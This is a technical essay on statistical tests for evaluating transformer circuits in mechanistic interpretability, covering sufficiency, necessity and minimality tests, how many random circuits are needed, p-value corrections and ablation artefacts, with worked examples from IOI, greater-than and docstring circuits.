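Including the internal edges makes little difference in the larger model. A random circuit with 90% of the 32,923 edges has about 29,631. If those include all 432 internal edges, the circuit still has 89.9% of the edges between components. In the docstring model, 30% of the 1,377 edges is about 413. If 96 of those are internal, only 317 remain, or 25% of the edges between components. A random circuit of the same nominal size would contain less of the model and probably make the test easier.

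The edge counts of small candidates change too. The paper's drawing of the docstring circuit shows about 13 head inputs that belong to the candidate. Adding an edge for each would raise the count from 24 to about 37. Random circuits matched to the candidate's size would then have to be about 50% larger, although the circuit itself hadn't changed.

One could also count edges more coarsely, treating a head's query, key and value inputs as one. If this reduced the docstring circuit to, say, 12 edges, the chance that a random circuit with 90% of the edges contains it would rise from 0.08 to 0.28 under independent sampling. The superset limit on q\* would fall from 0.92 to 0.72. For the IOI circuit, merging the inputs would divide the edge count by at most three, and the chance of containment would still be negligible.

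Shi and colleagues presented an earlier version at the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in July 2024, with nearly the same abstract as the final paper. Both abstracts report that the synthetic circuits fit the ideal properties well and that the circuits found in trained models fit them to varying degrees. According to the README, the main message is unchanged, but readers should consult the final version for the results.

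Shi and colleagues list sensitivity to how circuit size is measured as a limitation of their flexible tests. They also warn that researchers could misuse hypothesis tests through p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The sufficiency test gives experimenters several opportunities to do this, since they choose the size of the random circuits, the target quantile and the sampling procedure. Fixing these choices and the counting rule before scoring the candidate would remove most of these opportunities.

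## How many random circuits are enough: the ten-draw test of CD-T

The number of random circuits limits what a sufficiency test can show. Shi and colleagues drew 100 for each comparison. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies the test to circuits found by its own algorithm, CD-T, and may use only ten random circuits. With ten, a candidate can't pass at the usual 0.05 level even if it beats all of them.

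### How CD-T finds and tests circuits

CD-T splits a head's output into its average over a set of reference prompts and its deviation from that average. It then tracks both parts through the later layers to measure how much the deviation contributes to a target. The first target is the model's output. The heads that contribute most join the circuit and become the next targets, and the search continues backward through the model.

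The resulting circuits consist of attention heads, or of heads at particular token positions, and every MLP layer stays intact. For the test, Hsu and colleagues drew random sets of heads from the whole model. They didn't need to sample paths, because a head that stays in the circuit keeps its connections to the input and the output. They set q\* to 0.8 and varied the size of the random circuits.

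| Task | Nodes in the circuit | Share of the model's nodes | Largest random circuits it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Heads at token positions | 0.4% | About 60% of the model |
| Greater-than | Whole heads | 5.5% | About 60% |
| Docstring | Whole heads | 31.3% | About 80% |

The greater-than figure corresponds to 8 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and the docstring figure to 10 of 32.

These sizes are shares of heads, so they aren't comparable with the 90% and 30% that Shi and colleagues reported, which are shares of edges. A random set of 60% of the heads keeps only about 36% of the edges between heads, because both ends of an edge have to be in the set. However, it keeps every MLP.

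Hsu and colleagues measure faithfulness with the normalised score, where 1 is a perfect match. They don't specify whether a random circuit that scores 1.2 counts as better or worse than a candidate that scores 1.0. It should count as worse, because it is further from the model. The greater-than baseline also looks wrong. The paper lists a score of −2.095 with all heads ablated, but the score is a difference between two probabilities, which can't be below −1. The docstring table contains the same number. A wrong baseline wouldn't change which circuit is closer to the model, because it rescales every circuit's distance from 1 by the same factor.

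Supersets of the candidate explain little of the greater-than result. A random set of 60% of the heads has only about a 1.4% chance of containing all eight of the candidate's heads. If the candidate stops winning 80% of its comparisons at around this size, it must be losing mostly to sets that lack some of its heads. The intact MLPs may account for much of those sets' performance. For docstring, the chance that a random set contains the whole candidate is about 8% when the set has 80% of the heads and 31% when it has 90%. A target of 80% would be unreasonable at the 90% size, because even an ideal candidate might win only 69% of the time.

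### "80% more faithful"

The abstract describes the CD-T circuits as "80% more faithful" than random circuits of up to 60% of the model's size. The 80% refers to q\* = 0.8, the share of random circuits that the candidate beats, rather than to how much higher it scores (0.90 against 0.50, for example).

The share of random circuits that a candidate beats doesn't determine how far its score is above or below their average. Suppose a candidate scores 0.90, eight random circuits score 0.89 and two score 0.95. The candidate is more faithful than 80% of the random circuits but slightly less faithful than their average, which is 0.902. If all ten had scored 0.50, the candidate would have beaten 100% of them, with a score 80% higher than theirs.

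A separate experiment in the same paper shows the size of the advantage by plotting faithfulness against circuit size for CD-T, a rival method, and heads added in random order.

### What ten comparisons can show

Hsu and colleagues write that they sampled random circuits from the full model and "repeat the process for 10 times". The paper doesn't say whether this means ten random circuits of each size or ten rounds with an unstated number of circuits in each. If each round had 100 circuits, the sample would be more than large enough.

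If the test uses ten random circuits, a candidate can win at most ten comparisons. A candidate that beats exactly 80% of random circuits would win all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, which is more than twice the usual significance threshold of 0.05. At that threshold, ten wins can show only that the candidate beats more than about 74% of random circuits.

Eight wins out of ten would be much weaker evidence. The p-value for q\* = 0.8 would be 0.68, and a 95% confidence interval for the true share of random circuits the candidate beats would run from 44% to 97%. Winning 80% of the comparisons is therefore quite different from passing the test with a target of 0.8, and the paper's description of the test gives no p-value from which readers could tell which one is meant.

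The smallest useful reference set has just enough random circuits that beating all of them gives a p-value of 0.05 or less. For a target of q\*, its size is the smallest n for which (q\*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Target quantile | Smallest set in which a clean sweep passes | Chance that a candidate at the 0.99 quantile sweeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 29 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 59 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 299 | 5% |

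Four more circuits would thus have made a pass possible. For small models, there is little reason to stop at four more, since Shi and colleagues say their software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

### How often a good candidate fails

With the smallest set, a candidate must beat every random circuit to pass, so even very good candidates often fail. With 29 draws and a target of 0.9, a candidate that truly beats 95% of random circuits has only a 23% chance of passing (the power of the test).

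With more draws, a candidate can lose some comparisons and still pass. With 100 draws and a target of 0.9, it must win at least 96. A candidate that truly beats 95% of random circuits wins 95 on average, so it passes only about 44% of the time. The test's power rises to 82% for a candidate that beats 97% and to 95% for one that beats 98%.

Doubling the draws to 200 changes the requirement to 188 wins, or 94%. The candidate that beats 95% of random circuits then passes about 80% of the time. The closer a candidate's true win rate is to the target rate, the more draws it takes to distinguish them.

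A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is ordinary, especially when the reference set is small. If two circuits both truly beat 95% of random circuits, one will pass and the other will fail about half the time at 100 draws. Reporting the number of wins, or a confidence interval for the share of wins, would prevent readers from mistaking this split result for a difference between the circuits.

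### Two p-values for the same hundred wins

Researchers can also calculate a Monte Carlo p-value, which doesn't require a target quantile. If B is the number of random circuits and b is the number at least as faithful as the candidate, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit was drawn from the same distribution as the B random circuits. Under this hypothesis, and assuming no ties, the candidate is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places when the circuits are ranked by faithfulness. It comes first with probability 1/(B + 1) and in the top two with probability 2/(B + 1).

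A real example of 100 wins in 100 comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size. Every circuit beat all 100. For any one of them, the two methods give different p-values:

- In the quantile test with q\* = 0.9, the p-value is about 0.00003. One can conclude that the circuit beats more than 90% of such edge sets.
- The Monte Carlo p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. One can conclude that a randomly drawn edge set would do this well only about once in 101 attempts.

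The first number is much smaller because the question is easier. With a target of 0.99, the quantile test gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, for the same data. A hundred straight wins show that the circuit beats about 97% of random edge sets, but not that it beats 99%.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend the Monte Carlo formula for any number of draws. A small set only lowers the test's power. A circuit that beats all ten random circuits gets a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, so this test also can't reach 0.05 with ten circuits and needs at least 19.

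Without the added ones, the formula would be b/B, and a candidate that beat every random circuit would get a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth explain why this can't be right for permutation tests, where researchers shuffle the labels on their data to see what chance would produce. The full set of possible shuffles includes the original arrangement, so trying them all would give a p-value above zero. Trying only some of them can't provide stronger evidence than that. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that including the original arrangement among the shuffles turns the corrected formula into a simple fraction. In a circuit test, this means counting the candidate as a member of its own reference set.

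The mistake matters most when the set is small. A random circuit beats ten others one time in 11, so a researcher using b/B would report a p-value of zero for 9% of random circuits. With 100 draws, b/B is 0.05 or below for 5.9% of them instead of 5%.

Shi and colleagues use the uncorrected formula in a permutation test of whether the model's performance is independent of the complement's. They report a p-value of 0.000 for the greater-than task, which could be an exact zero or a small number rounded down. Their sufficiency test uses the binomial formula, so it doesn't have this problem.

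### Noise from the prompts

Drawing more random circuits doesn't reduce the noise that comes from scoring them on a limited set of prompts. Hsu and colleagues searched for circuits on 25 prompts for IOI and 100 for the other two tasks, then evaluated them on another 100. Separate prompts are important because a circuit chosen for its performance on certain prompts has an unfair advantage on them.

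Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how much faithfulness scores vary with the choice of prompts. They found circuits for variants of several tasks, such as IOI with two or three names, and tested each circuit on 200 prompts. They then drew two sets of 200 from those prompts, with replacement, and compared the circuit's scores on the two sets. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor.

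The median noise floor was 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness, with a range of 1.3 to 21.9. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it was 3.1 to 9.6 points. A floor of 5.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points for a single score, or nearly three if there were only 100 prompts. Rai and colleagues had to exclude one variant with a floor of about 122 points. The empty circuit scored almost as well as the full model in that variant, so normalising the score meant dividing by a number close to zero.

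Scoring every circuit on the same prompts removes much of this noise. Any prompts that are hard for all circuits lower the candidate's score and the random circuits' scores together. Suppose two circuits' scores vary equally from prompt to prompt and have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of the difference between their averages is then about a third of what it would be on separate sets of prompts. Rai and colleagues compare circuits on the same test set for this reason, so their noise floors are a cautious standard for such comparisons.

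The choice of prompts still adds some noise. Prompts that happen to suit the candidate help it in all 100 comparisons. To check for this, a researcher can store every circuit's score on every prompt, then resample the prompts many times and recount the wins each time without running the model again. If the number of wins ranges from 90 to 100, a result of 97 is less secure than it looks from the p-value alone.

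The candidate also depends on the prompts used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that the tests of Shi and colleagues apply to a fixed circuit. They reran a family of discovery algorithms on 100 resampled datasets for each of several tasks and models. On average, 56% of the edges found in at least one of two resulting circuits were in both. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap would share about 72% of their edges. The circuits also disagreed with the full model's answer on an average of 44% of inputs.

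The same concern applies to any circuit found from 25 prompts, though Méloux and colleagues didn't study CD-T. Passing the test shows that one circuit is better than chance. Showing that a discovery method reliably finds such circuits would require rerunning it on resampled prompts and testing the circuits from each run. Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 resamples and tentatively propose an average overlap of 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

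### Testing many sizes and tasks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

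Circuit studies involve fewer tests, but testing each of three circuits against random circuits of ten sizes still takes 30. If every null hypothesis were true, each test had exactly a 5% chance of a false pass and the tests were independent, there would be a 79% chance of at least one false pass. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving a limit of 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. With 100 draws and a target of 0.9, a candidate would then need 99 wins instead of 96. Reaching the limit with the Monte Carlo p-value would take at least 599 draws.

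P-values of zero are especially harmful here because they stay at zero after any correction for multiple testing. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would have a p-value of exactly zero and would remain significant at any level after correction.

For the 75 circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues, the choice of p-value determines whether a result stays significant after Bonferroni correction, which lowers the limit to 0.05/75, or about 0.0007. The quantile test with a target of 0.9 gives a p-value far below this limit. The Monte Carlo p-value of 0.01 is above it, and reaching the limit would take 1,499 draws. This doesn't cast doubt on the overall result, because if all 75 circuits were ordinary edge sets, fewer than one on average would beat all of the 100 random circuits it was compared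 with.

To test a claim that a circuit beats random circuits "up to 60%" of the model's size, a researcher can fix the sizes in advance, test them from smallest to largest at the full 0.05 level, and stop at the first failure. This doesn't require a Bonferroni correction over sizes, because a false pass can occur only if the candidate passes at the first size where the null hypothesis is true, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Tests across different tasks still need a correction because tasks have no natural order.

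One can also draw random circuits one at a time and stop as soon as the result is clear. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) describes how to do this in permutation tests by betting on each outcome, and the same idea works for the quantile test. With a target of 0.9, the stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.089 each time the candidate beats a random circuit and by 0.2 each time it loses. The candidate passes if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate truly beats at most 90% of random circuits, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

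A candidate that wins every comparison passes after 36 draws, and one that loses once early on passes after 56. The ordinary binomial test needs only 29 draws if the candidate wins them all, but with this test the researcher can check the result after every draw. Checking the binomial test that often, and stopping once the p-value fell below 0.05, would pass too many ordinary circuits.

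## Removing a circuit: random circuits from the whole model or only from the rest

The sufficiency test keeps the candidate circuit and removes everything else. Shi and colleagues also do the opposite, which they call knocking out the circuit. They remove the candidate's edges and run the rest of the model, the complement. If the circuit is responsible for the task, the complement should do the task badly.

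Ideally, the complement would retain no information about the task. Shi and colleagues test this by checking whether the complement's scores are statistically independent of the full model's. Of the four circuits from trained models, only the induction circuit passed, with a p-value of 0.67. The p-values for the other three were 0.01 or lower, so some information about the task remains outside those circuits.

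This standard is very strict. If removing a circuit cut the score on every prompt to a tenth of its original value, the circuit would clearly matter. But it would still fail, because the scores before and after removal would rise and fall together across prompts.

### The partial necessity test

The partial necessity test is more lenient. It compares the damage from removing the candidate with the damage from removing random circuits. Write M∖C for the model without the edges of circuit C, and F for the distance from the full model, as before. A high F now counts in the candidate's favour, because it means that the model misses those edges more. The null hypothesis is

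P(F(M∖C\*) > F(M∖Cʳ)) ≤ q\*,

or in words, removing the candidate does more damage than removing a random circuit at most a share q\* of the time. The test statistic is the share of random circuits in the reference set whose removal does less damage than the candidate's.

The other settings are the same as in the sufficiency test, so a candidate again needs at least 96 wins out of 100. In the main comparison, the random circuits are the same size as the candidate.

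### Two pools of random circuits

The researchers ran the test twice. In one version, they sampled paths only from the complement, so the random circuits shared no edges with the candidate. In the other, they sampled paths from the whole model, including the candidate's edges.

| Source of the random circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement only | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
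| Whole model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If the random circuits are drawn only from the complement, a pass means that the candidate's edges matter more to the task than a typical selection of the model's other edges. If they are drawn from the whole model, a pass means that removing a random circuit of the same size would rarely do as much damage as removing the candidate. Shi and colleagues describe the complement version as easier to pass. A circuit drawn from the whole model can contain some of the edges that make the candidate important, so removing it can do similar damage.

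Overlap is the natural explanation for the docstring result, because the candidate's own edges are the main difference between the two pools. If the candidate had failed because important edges lay outside it, random circuits from the complement should have revealed that too. The failure doesn't show that removing a random circuit is usually worse than removing the docstring circuit, because a candidate with 95 wins out of 100 still fails.

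### How much a random circuit overlaps with the candidate

If a random circuit has the same number of edges as the candidate, and every edge in the model is equally likely to be in it, the average overlap depends only on the candidate's size, m, and the number of edges in the model, N. The random circuit contains a fraction m/N of the candidate's m edges on average, which is m²/N edges.

Each of the four candidates makes up a small share of its graph. The docstring circuit that Hsu and colleagues found with CD-T makes up a large share, with 10 of the model's 32 heads, and one can apply the same calculation to heads.

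| Candidate | Share of the graph | Average overlap | Chance of no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, 6 of 257 edges | 2.3% | 0.14 edges | 87% |
| Docstring, 24 of 1,281 edges | 1.9% | 0.45 edges | 63% |
| Greater-than, 235 of 32,491 edges | 0.7% | 1.7 edges | 18% |
| IOI, 963 of 32,491 edges | 3.0% | 29 edges | Practically 0 |
| CD-T docstring, 10 of 32 heads | 31% | 3.1 heads | 1% |

For the CD-T circuit, the choice of pool would matter a lot, because nearly every random set of ten heads from the whole model would include some of the candidate's heads. The complement version wouldn't work for a candidate with more than half of the graph, because the complement would be too small to supply a circuit of the same size.

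The failure looks puzzling in the docstring row because almost two thirds of the random sets would miss the candidate entirely, and most of the others would share only one edge with it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) appears to count the connections inside heads as edges too, but even then the average overlap is only one edge.

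However, Shi and colleagues sample whole paths, which makes overlap far more common where it does the most harm. The docstring circuit described by Conmy and colleagues includes two of the eight heads in the model's last layer. The model has no MLPs, so each of these heads has only one outgoing edge, which leads to the output, and the candidate must include both edges.

Suppose again that a random walk chooses among all outgoing edges with equal probability, and that each head has separate query, key and value inputs. Such a walk passes through a last-layer head 96% of the time, and through one of the candidate's two heads 24% of the time. Collecting 24 edges takes nine or ten walks, so about nine in ten random circuits contain at least one of the candidate's two output edges, and nearly half contain both. If every edge were equally likely to be included, only about 4% would contain at least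 one of them.

Cutting both output edges stops the two heads from passing any information about the current prompt to the answer. If these edges are the candidate's only route to the output, cutting them should do much of the damage of removing all 24 edges. The candidate could then tie with or lose to random circuits often enough to fail, even though the average random circuit contains very few of its edges.

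Path sampling also makes the complement version easier to pass than it looks. Removing the candidate's edges cuts its two last-layer heads off from the output, so no complete path in the complement can go through them. Each of these heads has 75 incoming edges, because the input and each of the 24 earlier heads connect separately to its query, key and value. A random circuit from the complement can't include any of the two heads' 150 incoming edges, even though the candidate contains only a few of them. If the candidate has missed important ones, the test can't detect it.

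### Removing everything does less damage than removing the candidate

Shi and colleagues then increased the size of the random circuits to see when removing one would do more damage than removing the candidate. Larger random circuits should make this test harder to pass, and removing a candidate would presumably never do more damage than removing the whole model.

Yet for IOI and greater-than, removing the entire model under STR did less damage than removing the candidate alone, and the candidate's advantage stayed constant as the random circuits grew. With zero ablation, the anomaly disappeared, and the candidate's relative effect declined steadily as the random circuits grew.

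The result makes sense because removing every edge under STR gives the intact model's answer to the other prompt. In the IOI task, that prompt has different names, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should be near 0.

When only the candidate is removed, its edges carry information about the names in one prompt while the rest of the model processes the names in another, and the combination could favour the wrong name. If the full model's logit difference is 3.5, a logit difference of 0 after full removal gives a squared distance of 12.25. If removing only the candidate makes the model favour the wrong name by 1, the squared distance is 4.5², or 20.25, so this counts as more damage than full removal. Shi and colleagues don't report the scores that would show whether this happened.

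Hanna and colleagues saw a related effect in their greater-than experiment, where the model favoured invalid years overall when only their circuit received the "01" signals. The damage from full removal in this task depends heavily on the start years in the dataset. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model spreads its probability evenly over 02 to 99 when given the "01" prompt, and that it scores 0.8 on every original prompt.

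- If the original start year is 10, 89 of those 98 years are valid and nine are not. The score after full removal is 80/98, or 0.82, and the squared distance is almost 0.
- If the start year is 90, only nine years are valid. The score is −0.82 and the squared distance is about 2.6.

The same intervention thus looks harmless on one prompt and very damaging on the other, although it erases all information about the start year in both cases. On a dataset with many early start years, removing the whole model would seem to have only a mild effect.

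### Artefacts of the dataset

Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that knock-out damage is not enough to judge a circuit's quality, particularly under STR, because it is sensitive to artefacts of the validation dataset.

de Bos and Garriga-Alonso provide independent evidence of this sensitivity, though they measured circuits that remained in place after everything else was removed. They first paired every original prompt with every replacement prompt. They then repeated the measurement with the more restrictive pairs from the original studies, in which, for example, both IOI prompts mention the same place and object. The average KL divergence between circuit and model fell sharply.

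| Circuit | Any replacement prompt | Matched replacement prompt |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 0.08 |

Both columns used the same circuits and models. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst results with free pairing involved the same replacement prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word didn't appear in the original prompt. Stored signals evidently add content from the replacement prompt, which can change the score by more than removing information does.

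Shi and colleagues also suggest that the pattern may arise because every edge in the circuit is essential, so that removing any of them does about as much damage as removing them all. Their results count against this, since they could drop about half of the greater-than circuit's edges without making it less faithful. It also couldn't explain why removing the whole model does less damage than removing the candidate, only why the two might do equal damage.

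The anomaly weakens two of the passes against the whole-model pool. If removing all of GPT-2 small does less damage than removing the IOI circuit, it is not impressive that removing the IOI circuit does more damage than removing a random 3% of the model. The same applies to greater-than. The induction result is more convincing because it comes from zero ablation. Repeating the IOI and greater-than tests at equal size under zero ablation, and reporting how many wins each circuit gets, would show how much of their advantage depends on the replacement prompts.

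### What damage can't measure

Even without artefacts, a set of edges can be vital to a task without being the mechanism that performs it. The output of GPT-2 small has 157 incoming edges. Cutting only these has the same effect as removing the entire model, because nothing else reaches the output. Adding an edge from the input to each of the 156 heads and MLP layers would turn them into a proper circuit with 313 edges, about 1% of the model and a third as many as the IOI circuit. Under zero ablation, few random circuits of its size could do as much damage when removed. But this circuit would be the same for every task and contain no connections between heads, so it couldn't explain how the model finds the right name.

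The opposite error can occur when a circuit performs the task but removing it does little damage because another part of the model takes over. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a study of the parts of language models that predict a token from the one before it, notes that redundancy can make a component matter only after the primary circuit is gone. Removing that component alone would then have no visible effect. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared its circuits with random edge removals, and also looked for such backups by deleting each circuit and searching the remaining graph for another.

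Reporting performance after removal shows how much damage the removal did, which a count of wins doesn't. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that removing their circuits for the copying task left the model with an accuracy of 0% in 69 of 75 cases and 0.44% in the other six. The models evidently can't do the task without those edges. Removing the output edges in the GPT-2 example would also produce a low score, so a low score after removal is most informative for a circuit that can also do the task on its own.

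## Random added paths as a standard for single edges

A circuit can beat nearly every random circuit and still contain edges it doesn't need. Shi and colleagues therefore also run what they call the minimality test on each edge of a candidate circuit. Removing almost any edge changes the score a little, so they need a standard for how large a change makes an edge count as necessary. To set that standard, they add random paths to the candidate and measure how much the score changes when they remove an added edge.

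### Adding a path and cutting it

The effect of an edge e in a circuit C is

δ(e, C) = the average over prompts of |s(C) − s(C without e)|,

where s is the task score. Taking the absolute value on each prompt keeps increases on some prompts from cancelling decreases on others. To find out how large this effect is for edges that presumably don't matter, the researchers proceed as follows.

1. Add a random path to the candidate that brings at least one new edge. The result is called an inflated circuit.
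2. Choose one of the new edges at random.
3. Remove it and record the change in the inflated circuit's score.
4. Repeat with another random path, always starting from the original candidate.

They collected 10,000 of these reference edges for IOI and for greater-than, and 1,000 for each of the other circuits.

In the toy graph with heads A, B, C and D, suppose the candidate is the path I-A-C-O and the random path is I-B-C-O, which adds the edges I-B and B-C. If the inflated circuit scores 0.82 on every prompt and removing B-C lowers this to 0.80, the reference effect is 0.02. If removing A-C from the candidate lowers its score from 0.80 to 0.30, that edge has an effect of 0.50, well above the reference effect.

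Under STR, removing I-B would have had the same effect as removing B-C, since B would have no live input. When an added path leaves the candidate and rejoins it later, removing any one of its edges disables the whole path. The reference effects therefore measure what an entire random path adds to the candidate, while each of the candidate's own edges may be only one of many inputs to a component.

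### Every edge counts as necessary until shown otherwise

For an edge e\* of the candidate C\*, the null hypothesis is

P(δ(e\*, C\*) > δ(eᴵ, Cᴵ)) > q\*,

where Cᴵ is a random inflated circuit, eᴵ is the new edge removed from it, and q\* is again 0.9. In words, the edge matters more than 90% of random added edges. The researchers count how many reference edges it beats and calculate the probability of so few wins if its true rate were 90%. If this probability is low enough, they declare the edge unnecessary.

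This test reverses the burden of proof used in the sufficiency test, so an edge stays in the circuit unless the data show that it doesn't stand out from the random added paths.

The standard is still demanding. With 10,000 reference edges, an edge with a larger effect than 80% of them would come out ahead in about 8,000 comparisons, short of the required 9,000, and would be classified as unnecessary. "Unnecessary" thus means that an edge isn't in the top tenth, and such an edge can still have an effect. Conversely, if the reference effects are all tiny, an edge with a negligible effect can count as necessary.

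### Correcting for hundreds of edges

A circuit fails the minimality test if even one of its edges turns out to be unnecessary. Testing all 963 edges of the IOI circuit at the 0.05 level could produce dozens of false alarms, so Shi and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.05 by the number of edges. The last column of the table gives the resulting cut-offs, calculated from the binomial distribution.

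| Circuit | Edges tested | Corrected significance level | Reference edges | Unnecessary if it beats at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 6 | 0.0083 | 1,000 | 87.6% |
| Docstring | 24 | 0.0021 | 1,000 | 87.1% |
| Greater-than | 235 | 0.00021 | 10,000 | 88.9% |
| IOI | 963 | 0.00005 | 10,000 | 88.8% |

A level this strict requires many reference edges. With only 100, an IOI edge would count as unnecessary only if it beat 76 or fewer of them. An edge that truly beats 80% of reference edges would be counted as unnecessary only 19% of the time, compared with 87% without the correction. With 1,000 reference edges, the test would nearly always flag that edge as unnecessary, but would flag one that beats 88% only about 3% of the time. With 10,000, it would flag the 88% edge 99% of the time.

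The minimality test becomes easier to pass when there are too few reference edges. With four, an IOI edge that lost every comparison would have a p-value of 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, which is above the corrected significance level, so every circuit of that size would pass as minimal. Having too few random circuits has the opposite effect on the sufficiency test, making it impossible to pass.

The correction also favours large circuits, because the significance level falls with each edge tested. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the edges declared unnecessary, is less conservative. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when it selects strongly coupled pairs of heads. The procedure sorts the m p-values and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most k × 0.05/m. If 193 of the IOI circuit's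 edges qualified as unnecessary, the p-value limit would be about 0.01 instead of 0.00005, and we would expect at most about ten of those edges to be mistakes.

### When the added path does something

Shi and colleagues assume that the added path is irrelevant to the circuit's performance. They can't use the candidate's own unnecessary edges as a reference, because the test is supposed to find those. But a random path can easily affect performance, especially if the candidate is incomplete.

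Suppose the candidate circuit lacks an important head, and 20% of the reference edges lie on detours through that head. If these edges have larger effects than any candidate edge, no candidate edge can have a larger effect than more than 80% of the reference set. With 10,000 reference edges, the test would then classify every edge in the circuit as unnecessary, even though the problem is the missing head.

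Added paths can also affect the output without being part of the mechanism. In the IOI task, an added path can mix the names from two prompts, which can shift the answer in either direction. A random walk favours late layers, where an added path may lead almost directly to the output. Either kind of active path raises the standard and makes the candidate circuit look less minimal than it is.

One could check the assumption by comparing each inflated circuit with the original candidate. If most additions barely change the score but a few change it a lot, the components in those few are worth investigating. But removing those additions from the reference set would be risky, because dropping the largest effects after seeing the results makes every candidate edge look more important.

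### Half of greater-than and a fifth of IOI

The induction circuit and both Tracr circuits passed the minimality test, while the IOI and greater-than circuits failed. The Tracr results are reassuring because the correct circuits are known, and all of their edges stood out from the reference edges.

A circuit can fail the test because of a single superfluous edge, so Shi and colleagues also removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. They could remove about 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit (about 117) and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit (roughly 190) without loss of faithfulness.

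The IOI circuit's faithfulness didn't decline steadily as Shi and colleagues removed more edges. They attribute this to complex mechanisms such as the negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the right name. Overshooting the full model's logit difference could also contribute. When Miller and colleagues ran the IOI circuit with edge ablation, its logit difference was close to 150% of the full model's. If the model's value is 3.5 and the circuit's is 5.25, removing an edge that adds 0.5 to the circuit's value brings it closer to the model's, while removing an edge from a negative head moves it further away. Miller and colleagues used mean ablation rather than STR, so the circuit may not overshoot by as much in the minimality experiment.

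The same example shows a limitation of δ, which measures how much the circuit's score changes but not whether it moves toward or away from the model's score. An edge can therefore count as necessary even if the circuit would be more faithful without it.

A circuit can beat random circuits even if it contains superfluous edges, because the sufficiency test compares only faithfulness, and an edge that does nothing leaves faithfulness unchanged. For example, the greater-than circuit beats random circuits that contain 90% of the model's edges, although half of its own edges are dispensable. A high quantile among random circuits is therefore not evidence that a circuit is as small as it could be.

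### Two answers for docstring

The paper is inconsistent about whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The main table, introduction and results section all list it as passing, but the appendix states that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the reference edges.

The table's caption adds to the confusion. It defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which in this test means that the circuit has unnecessary edges. But a tick in the text means a pass, so the caption is probably wrong. Different edge counts don't seem to explain the conflict, because the appendix's plot of single-edge effects covers 24 docstring edges, the same number that the main text uses.

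One of the two statements may instead be left over from the workshop version, since some results changed when the researchers rewrote their code for the final version. The blei-lab README gives a command for running a chosen test on a chosen task, so rerunning the docstring test should show which statement is correct.

Shi and colleagues explain that a small subset of the docstring circuit's edges can be removed, even though the circuit is minimal, because the reference edges all have effects of approximately zero. This fits the main table, since an edge with a tiny effect can still exceed references that are closer to zero. For the appendix to be right, more than half of the circuit's edges would have to be about as inactive as the random additions. Comparisons between numbers this small might also depend on rounding errors, which a rewrite of the code could change. Whether the main table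 or the appendix is right, the circuit contains a few edges that do almost nothing.

### Edges that matter only together

Testing edges one at a time can't establish that a circuit is as small as possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of minimality:

- A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any set of components breaks it.
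- It is cardinally minimal if no valid circuit has fewer components.

The test of Shi and colleagues is closest to local minimality, although it measures the size of each edge's effect, not whether removing the edge breaks the circuit. If one edge raises the logit difference by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing either one alone has a large effect, so both look necessary, but removing both leaves the logit difference unchanged.

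Redundancy causes the opposite error. If either of two edges is enough, each looks unnecessary when tested alone, but removing both destroys the circuit, so deleting every edge the test flags would be a mistake. Chen, Zhu and colleagues call such a pair of edges an OR gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*.

Wang and colleagues had used a different check on the IOI circuit that can detect such backups. For each component, they looked for a set of other components whose removal makes that component matter. Shi and colleagues object that this requires a search through many circuits and doesn't provide a reference distribution for deciding whether an effect is significant.

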